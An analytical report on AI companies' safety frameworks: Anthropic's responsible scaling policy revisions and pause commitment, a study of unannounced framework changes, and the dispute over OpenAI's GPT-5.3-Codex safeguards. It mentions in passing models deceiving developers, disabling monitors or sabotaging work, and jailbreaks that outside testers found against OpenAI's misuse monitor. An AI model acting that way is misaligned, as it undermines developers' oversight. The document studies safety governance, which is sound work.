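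The classifiers are still the best evidence that the policy was substantive. Anthropic says it developed more accurate ones to comply with ASL-3. This is the company's own account, and it also reports that some other developers have built similar filters, so it might have developed them without the policy. But the policy probably sped up the work, because a launch depended on meeting a written requirement.

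On May 14, 2025, shortly before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the security requirement in version 2.2 of the policy. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government. Now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic explains in the changelog that accompanies its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the biological threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights.

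This reasoning is plausible, although a single thief could put the weights online for anyone to use. The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it, and its update log calls the change a "minor revision" to a footnote. Anthropic disclosed the change and gave its reasons. It may have noticed the problem only when its security staff had to turn the footnote into actual controls, but the standard it met in May 2025 was still easier than the one it had promised to meet until that month.

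### The exception in a footnote

The pause commitment had never been absolute. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through versions of the policy. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent.

The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader by no longer requiring an emergency. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, it promised to press the US government to regulate the risk.

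In its summary of the 2024 changes, Anthropic says it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, and it does not list the broader exception among the notable changes. Someone who read the summary but skipped the footnotes would have thought the commitment was as firm as before. The main text gave the same impression, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

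### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. The largest change was to separate the safeguards Anthropic would maintain regardless of what other companies did from those it recommended for the whole industry but would not promise to adopt alone.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind a model | Anthropic won't train or deploy it, unless it invokes the escape clause | No general commitment to pause; delays in two situations that depend on competitors |
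| Help with chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better, whatever competitors do |
| Theft of weights by states | Stronger security required at higher capability levels | Stronger security recommended for the industry |
| AI that does AI research | Written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Safety goals, once AI could double the pace of progress |
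| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic gave up promises about later, more dangerous models but, as Williams and Freund point out, did not remove any safeguard already in use.

In its argument on security, Anthropic says the higher levels might be impossible for one company. It cites the research organization RAND, which describes its highest security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible". But the standard that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations was SL4, one level lower. RAND's assessment of SL5 doesn't show that SL4 was impossible, though SL4 is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers and may well be extremely expensive.

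*Risk Reports* are the more important of the two new instruments. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some of those it uses only internally. In each report, Anthropic must assess the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because competitors are creating similar dangers anyway, the report must be approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the directors. Version 3.0 requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic published the first report with the new policy, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to a redacted one from August 2026, so the company has kept up the practice for at least six months.

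The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but it promises to grade its own progress openly. By April 2 it had achieved two, launching "moonshot" research projects on security and completing an internal report on how its data retention policies could be changed to improve safeguards. Both were easy to verify inside the company, but a company can launch a project without learning anything from it. Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which should give better evidence of whether the Roadmap works.

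### What is left of the pause

Under Version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse.

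Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which is also the one it cited as its reason for rewriting the policy.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April, it clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. Anthropic now says in the policy that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological weapon.

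Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts something from a public Risk Report. But Anthropic no longer has to show the completely unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It now has to show it to at least 200 employees, which is still a lot of potential whistleblowers. Anthropic said that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

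The definition of "highly capable" has been the hardest to settle. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified the rate of progress. If better chips and methods together normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, doubling the rate of progress would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective in a year.

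In July Anthropic added that a dramatic boost from AI would not count if overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress had slowed. This fits its aim of detecting runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could be doing a great deal of the research without triggering this part of the definition. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost would still count. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and both promises to delay depend on that decision.

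### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by the most careful developer might achieve little, because the danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while the one that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

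This is a real problem, but the argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its models. The argument depends on the assumption that Anthropic's research and example at the frontier do more good than a pause would do by alarming governments and the public. Nobody has measured either effect. Anthropic concedes in the same passage that the situation "has not yet arisen". It changed the policy because it expected the old commitment to become harmful, before the commitment had forced it to fall behind.

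A further argument is that the old policy created incentives that could, over time, distort the evidence it relied on. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so an employee interpreting a borderline score would know that one reading might delay the company by months. With less at stake under the new policy, Anthropic can more easily admit that a model is dangerous.

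The same objection would apply to any rule with consequences, including the two delays Anthropic kept. Another remedy would be to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says there are no well-established organizations for reviewing its reports. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them, for example by committing in advance to work with them.

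Karnofsky made the case at greater length in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), and anticipated that some people would be upset. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always said it might if competitors didn't follow similar rules. But he conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

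### The case against

Many readers got that impression, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct it. Some of those readers now trust the company's other commitments less. The policy had helped establish Anthropic's reputation for caution and had influenced other companies' frameworks and several laws, and Anthropic kept those benefits when it withdrew the promise.

Critics can also point to the timing. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgment than it would have liked. Under version 2.2, crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own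 goals. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and that requirement.

Moving a threshold as models approach it is a warning sign. In this case, however, the nearest requirement was to produce a document, and Anthropic had already published a similar one, a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic would have had to pause only if it couldn't make a convincing case. The record therefore supports the claim that the old policy was about to require more of Anthropic, but not the stronger claim that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment to avoid an imminent pause.

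Williams and Freund's reaction was "rather negative" at first but became more positive as they studied the details. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they value the Risk Reports, especially for covering models the company uses internally. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They think it could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models.

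They also worry that other companies will weaken their frameworks and cite Anthropic as the reason. xAI dropped its numerical limit on lying four months later, though there is no public evidence that the two decisions are connected.

### Is an honest weaker promise better?

Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company "won't" follow in practice. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own account would have meant losing its influence. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which is what it did.

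The second option would probably have been the worst, because it would have produced the gap between policy and practice that Bromley and Powell describe while the public still expected Anthropic to pause. Lawmakers who expect companies to stop voluntarily have less reason to give anyone the power to stop them. Anthropic could have hidden the problem even more thoroughly. It had never defined ASL-4 or ASL-5, so it could have written requirements it already met and announced full compliance. It says it considered this and decided it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Rewriting the policy openly at least let critics object to the change.

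But the comparison depends on knowing that Anthropic would have broken the promise, and its mixed record under the old policy doesn't tell us what it would have done when faced with a pause. It built the ASL-3 safeguards and held itself to the testing schedule closely enough to report being three days late, but it also relaxed several requirements.

A promise can also be useful even if the company may eventually break it. While the pause commitment existed, an employee who thought the safeguards were late could appeal to it, and a public breach would have been embarrassing. Williams and Freund themselves expect the new policy to lack this effect. If Anthropic concluded in a Risk Report that the danger was unacceptable but the release was justified, readers would probably react less strongly than they would to a broken promise to stop.

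Like xAI with its limit on lying, Anthropic could have kept its pause commitment and published its reasons, with the board's approval, whenever it departed from it. The Risk Reports already include most of what this process would need, but version 3.0 usually sets no rule for Anthropic to depart from.

The weaker promise is better than a strong one that the company privately expects to break, but it is less clearly better than a strong one that the company is unsure of keeping, which may be closer to what Anthropic had. Anthropic was also late to be honest about the change. It could have said plainly in 2024, when it widened the escape clause, that its commitment now depended on its competitors.

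### The six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. Amodei said that Anthropic had recently decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

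This looks a lot like the company's 2023 promise to hold up training while safeguards caught up. Yet nothing in version 3.4 of the policy seems to have required it. One promise to delay requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon match Anthropic, which the company could hardly have had, since Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other requires strong evidence that every relevant competitor has contained the risk, and Amodei's essay argues for new laws partly because voluntary action isn't enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's recent measures as "voluntary and unilateral" steps that it hopes to formalize over time.

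It is less certain whether the old policy would have required the delay. If Anthropic thought its existing security would leave the next model dangerously exposed, version 2.2 would have required it to wait. But Amodei says only that the company chose a higher standard, not that the risk would otherwise have been unacceptable.

The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up time for safety, but poor evidence that its published policy constrains it. The delay appears in the same essay in which Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances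 sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

Outsiders also have trouble verifying the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was using its computers for the next stage of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic had also become a listed company less than two weeks earlier, so shareholders could sue if it misled the public about its next product. These are reasons to believe Amodei, but a record of when the run was originally due to start would be stronger evidence.

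The effect on the pace of AI is probably small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled it for *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and estimated that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is much shorter than the delay largely because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and the eventual training run can benefit from it.

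Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to develop more capable ones. It has adopted this wait only as an experiment. The same forecasters estimate that maintaining it throughout a period of rapid acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

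These estimates measure how much later dangerous models would arrive, while Anthropic's stated purpose was to have better security and alignment when training began. A delay of two or three days could matter a lot if the company used the six weeks to stop someone from stealing the weights. Outsiders could judge that only if Anthropic published the standard it set for itself and reported, before pretraining starts in January, whether it had met that standard.

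## Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its pause commitment, but in the same revision it changed dozens of other commitments, and its explanation didn't identify many of those changes. Outsiders judge a company's conduct against the text of its framework, so if the company weakens a promise and nobody notices, conduct that would have broken the old promise looks compliant. A *silent revision* is a material change to a published commitment that the company's own account of the revision doesn't identify. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, published the first systematic measurement of silent revisions in September 2026.

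### How Zhu counted the changes

Sixteen companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an organization that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that have published one. Zhu collected every public version of those twelve frameworks, 43 texts in all, along with whatever each company had published about its revisions. Five of the companies had issued only one version. For the other seven, Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

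A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who takes part, how firm the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording that changes none of these is not material.

Zhu classified each material change by what a person would learn from the company's account alone. A change is *announced* if that person would learn that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is *partly announced* if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without making clear what happened to the commitment. It is *silent* if the account mentions neither.

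Meta announced a serious weakening of its framework in its 2026 changelog, which states that the response to a "high" risk result went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI, by contrast, weakened a commitment in its 2025 revision without announcing it. In its first framework, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The new version has only an optional clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the changelog's twelve items mentions the difference.

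Zhu turns these codes into two rates:

> Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
>
> Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes in that revision. It announced 18, partly announced 14 by alluding to them without describing them, and did not mention 10. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is therefore (10 + 14) / 42 = 0.57, and the lenient rate, which does not, is 10/42 = 0.24.

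### Google DeepMind's missing "2x"

A company can announce a framework update but leave out important changes. Under version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reached the first level of the threshold for speeding up AI research if it resulted in AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, from September 2025, changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" these definitions, but an outsider can no longer tell whether a 50% speedup would count, or which years to compare it with.

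The "2x" was only an example, and under Zhu's rules a change to an example isn't material unless it alters the commitment. But Google DeepMind also removed the baseline years. The two texts Zhu prints show another change in the same sentence that may matter more. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, and the new one covers a model that "has been used" to do so. Taken literally, the new wording would not cover a model that could double the pace of research until someone had used it for that.

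Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, had already noticed the missing figure, along with several other changes in version 3.0. Google DeepMind had replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw the framework with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It had also changed a statement that it "will" update its safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough) to say that it "may" do so if monitoring after release makes this necessary. Any of these edits might have a good reason, but Stelling and colleagues point out that without a changelog that explains them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is learning or lowering its standards.

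### What the counts show

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account from the company.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (2024) | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI 2 (2025) | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (2025) | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
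| Microsoft (2026) | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 3.0 (2026) | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 2 (2026) | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (2026) | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2.0 (2026) | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Long accounts were not much better than short ones. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, while Google DeepMind's list for version 3.1, which had the lowest rates, took 358. Lists did slightly better than prose (61% against 70% on the strict reading), but with only eight revisions the difference could be chance. Zhu also found that accounts with more separate items tended to have lower rates, but OpenAI and Microsoft had strict rates of 57% and 86% despite publishing the same number of items per change (twelve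 for 42 changes and six for 21). The content of each item probably matters more than the number of items.

In version 3.0, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. It clearly announced the end of the general pause commitment, but did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline. It also moved its commitments on security audits to a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and did not connect the two in its account of the changes. That document has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three by the time Zhu looked for them, so readers couldn't check the changelog against them.

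Stelling and colleagues cite the same revision as evidence that companies can revise their frameworks more openly, since Anthropic published its reasoning in detail. Both their point and Zhu's count are fair. Anthropic explained its main decision unusually well, but a reader would have had to compare the two versions to find most of the other changes.

xAI has no rate at all, because it published no account of any of its four revisions. The first, in February 2025, contained one material change. The August 2025 version contained 34, of which 17 were weakenings and seven were additions, and the December version contained nine, mostly additions. The June 2026 version, which dropped the numerical limit on lying, contained 44, including 24 weakenings. The overall rate of 64% leaves out all 88 of these changes. Counting them as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate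 to about 43%. A table that ranked companies by Zhu's rate would therefore omit the one that had explained least.

Some companies also replaced a file without giving it a new version label. Zhu found nine cases, most of them harmless corrections such as the spelling of a contributor's name. The exception was Meta, which in March 2025 made two material changes to a framework it still called version 1.1. One change deleted "match or" from the scope, so the framework still covered models that exceeded the most capable existing ones but no longer covered models that only matched them.

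### How reliable the counts are

Zhu is the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 cases individually and spot-checked the others. Later checks also used Claude models, two of which independently coded a sample of fifty cases. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on which changes the company had announced. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, they scored 0.59 and 0.60 on that second question, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

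The strict rate seems fairly stable despite this. On the sample, it was 52% and 55% using the two models' codes, compared with 58% using Zhu's. The lenient rate has changed much more, falling from 53% in an earlier round of coding to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, mostly because changes first coded as silent were recoded as partly announced.

Anthropic makes Claude, and its two framework revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Anthropic's rates are near or below the average, so there is no strong sign of favoritism, but models from one developer may share misreadings. Adding a second human coder would help more than adding another model.

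The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. A company that describes its changes by theme looks worse if one theme contains ten commitments. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Every material change also counts equally, so a company that announced the one change that mattered and omitted nine minor ones would have a 90% rate of unannounced changes. Marquis and colleagues could weight pollutants by the damage they do, but nobody has a comparable scale for safety commitments. There is also no comparison with other industries, so it isn't clear whether 64% is unusually high.

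### Carelessness or good appearances

Zhu traced 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, and 230 of them (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Zhu counts 54 changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings; without them, the share falls to 70%. Neither figure includes the 173 new commitments. Adding those to the 76 changes that strengthened a commitment gives 249 changes towards greater obligation, slightly more than the 230 away from it. The 75% figure therefore doesn't show that frameworks became weaker overall, although many of the additions may be minor.

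On the strict reading, companies made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu uses this difference to test two explanations from sociology.

One explanation for unannounced changes is *structural secrecy*, which Diane Vaughan used to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. In a specialized organization, each group sees only its own work, so nobody sees how small deviations add up. The policy staff at an AI company might write a changelog of the changes they intended without knowing that a lawyer had changed "will" to "may" elsewhere in the document. The omissions would then be random. The other explanation is decoupling. An organization that wants to keep up appearances will describe what it has added and say less about what it has loosened, so the omitted changes should mostly be ones that weaken the framework.

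Zhu concludes that structural secrecy fits the many partly announced changes, but only decoupling fits the difference between weakenings and strengthenings. The data support this less firmly than the two percentages suggest, because the difference almost disappears on the lenient reading, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Companies mentioned both about equally often but described the weakenings less clearly. The result therefore depends on the line between announced and partly announced changes, the distinction on which the coders disagreed most.

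The sample is also small. By Zhu's test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but the test treats all the changes as independent, even though changes in the same revision share an author and a changelog. Zhu makes this objection to the same kind of test when comparing lists with prose. Looking at each revision separately is safer. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were a coin toss, seven or more would come out that way about 3.5% of the time. But OpenAI's revision contained only two strengthenings, and in Anthropic's version 3.0 the rates were almost equal, with 77% of weakenings and 75% of strengthenings silent.

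The new commitments also fit poorly with the decoupling explanation. A company managing its image should advertise them, yet 62% went unannounced on the strict reading, not far below the figure for weakenings. Structural secrecy could also, by itself, make weakenings somewhat more likely to go unannounced. The team behind a new safeguard usually wants people to know about it, whereas no one has the same reason to publicize softened wording. Zhu raises a similar possibility, that the people who write changelogs may simply favor the new measures, and does not infer intent.

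Decoupling is a slightly odd name for this pattern, because Zhu examines only documents, not what companies do. A company that quietly deletes a promise it was already breaking has narrowed the gap between its policy and its practice. Silent weakening more closely resembles the selective disclosure that Marquis and colleagues measured. The published documents can't show whether the people who wrote the changelogs knew what they were leaving out, but drafts and internal messages would.

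### What the law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material". A California Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' disclosures.

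The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a company to give each update to its safety framework a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". The company must also give the unredacted text to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, within five business days of approving it. It has to publish only a summary of the framework, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

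Signing the Code is voluntary but gives companies a recognized way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't listed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. All the revisions Zhu traced came before that date, so they aren't evidence of how well the EU's rules work when the Commission enforces them.

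Both sets of rules leave room for unannounced changes, because a company can explain why it changed a framework without listing what it changed. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, which its changelog described as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". This entry gives a reason and arguably describes the change, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that Microsoft had doubled the interval, and might guess that regulation had made the discussions more frequent.

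California's law took effect in January 2026. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made a difference. xAI's unexplained June 2026 revision removed the company's only numerical limit on lying, which looks like a material modification. xAI evidently thought the law applied to it, since it had claimed compliance for the previous version. Zhu doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law. There may also be a changelog that only the AI Office has seen, which would help European regulators but not the California public.

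### Redlines and lists of changes

Anthropic has published a redline, a copy of the framework with every change marked, for five of its revisions. Zhu tested the redline for the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 by tracing all 61 commitments. Five had changed materially, and the redline showed all five. A reader of the two written summaries that Anthropic published with it would have fully understood only three of those changes. The other two concerned how Anthropic uses staff feedback on its Risk Reports and which internal models those reports cover.

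Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. An entry for Google DeepMind's threshold might have looked like this:

> The revision weakened AI research, level 1. It removed "(e.g. 2x)" and "2020-2024", which made the text less specific. It also replaced "can or has been used" with "has been used", so the text no longer covers a model that nobody has used for this purpose.

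A redline would not necessarily satisfy this duty, though Zhu writes that it would do so automatically. Six of the 15 marked passages in the redline Zhu tested were editorial, and Anthropic did not state the direction of two of the material changes anywhere. A redline of a complete rewrite such as version 3.0 would be mostly crossed-out paragraphs. Anyone who has both versions can make a redline with ordinary software, but only the company can supply its own statement of which changes matter and what they do, and critics could then hold it to that statement. It would probably be best to require both, so that readers can use the redline to check the company's statement.

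The main drawback is that companies would argue about what counts as material, and a cautious legal department might list everything. Still, a company has to know what it changed before it can approve the new version, so writing the changes down should take little extra work. METR's (2025) template for frameworks that follow the EU Code already includes a changelog section.

### Who is watching

Until companies publish such lists, outsiders have to find the changes themselves. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul promise, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept it. It also runs the AI Policy Watchtower, a public log of announced and unannounced edits to AI companies' policy documents. The log can alert people to a change soon after it happens, whereas Zhu's study covered nearly three years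 of revisions at once. But the log doesn't measure how much of a revision a company has disclosed, so it can't show whether an unannounced edit is typical of that company.

Stelling and colleagues, working at the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the strongest commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. The researchers acknowledge that the scores cover what companies wrote, not what they did.

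Grades like these go out of date when a company revises its framework. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft's description of its governance 90%, the highest score of any company, partly because Microsoft had committed to reviews every six months. Microsoft has since dropped that commitment. Zhu recommends that anyone who grades a framework state which version they read and grade it again after each revision. The AI Office receives the updates from every company that signs the safety chapter, so it could calculate each company's silent revision rate.

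## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed safeguard clause

A company and its critics can also disagree about what an unchanged commitment means. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, and a watchdog group accused it of leaving out safeguards that its safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework didn't require them in this case, but admitted that the wording of the relevant table entry was ambiguous. The meaning of that entry was also a legal question, because a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish.

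### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a policy for preventing severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Version 2, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability. A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked, including that OpenAI can measure the capability and that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion, which the first version covered, didn't meet the criteria, so OpenAI now handles it under other policies.

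A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk.

| Category | What makes a model High | What OpenAI then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | It gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | It removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish | Security controls, safeguards against misuse for external release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
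| AI self-improvement | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls |

The Critical level is for models that create a kind of threat with no precedent. If a model reaches it, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop people from doing harm with the model, while safeguards against misalignment are meant to stop the model itself from acting against its developers' intentions, perhaps by deceiving them or disabling a monitor. Misalignment safeguards matter inside the company because staff may give a model access to OpenAI's own computers long before the public can use it.

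Before a deployment, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the model's capabilities and, where needed, another on its safeguards. The chief executive or the chief executive's delegate appoints the group's members from among OpenAI's leaders. The group only makes recommendations, but the chief executive or delegate makes the final decision, can accept any remaining risk, and can act without consulting the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

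OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI didn't invoke this clause in the report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex.

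### What OpenAI did before the release

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking tests. In one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model's capability was High, but couldn't rule it out, so it took a cautious approach.

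Because of this decision, OpenAI used an automated monitor to catch dangerous requests, sent some of them to a less capable model, and required customers who often used the riskiest functions to verify their identity. Outside testers spent more than 3,500 hours attacking part of the monitor and found six jailbreaks that worked on every sample request. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI acknowledged these gaps but judged the safeguards sufficient as a whole.

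OpenAI had done much less to guard against the model misbehaving inside the company. It had been monitoring internal use for five months, but said in the system card that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report would require. It included a note explaining why it thought the framework didn't require more.

### The accusation and OpenAI's reply

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the dispute five days after the model's release. The Midas Project, the nonprofit that logs changes to AI companies' policies, said that a High rating in cybersecurity triggered the requirement for misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires companies to do little more than choose a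 safety plan and be honest about it.

OpenAI answered that the safeguards are necessary only when a model also has *long-range autonomy*. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack. An OpenAI spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. The company said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law.

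Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

### Testing both readings

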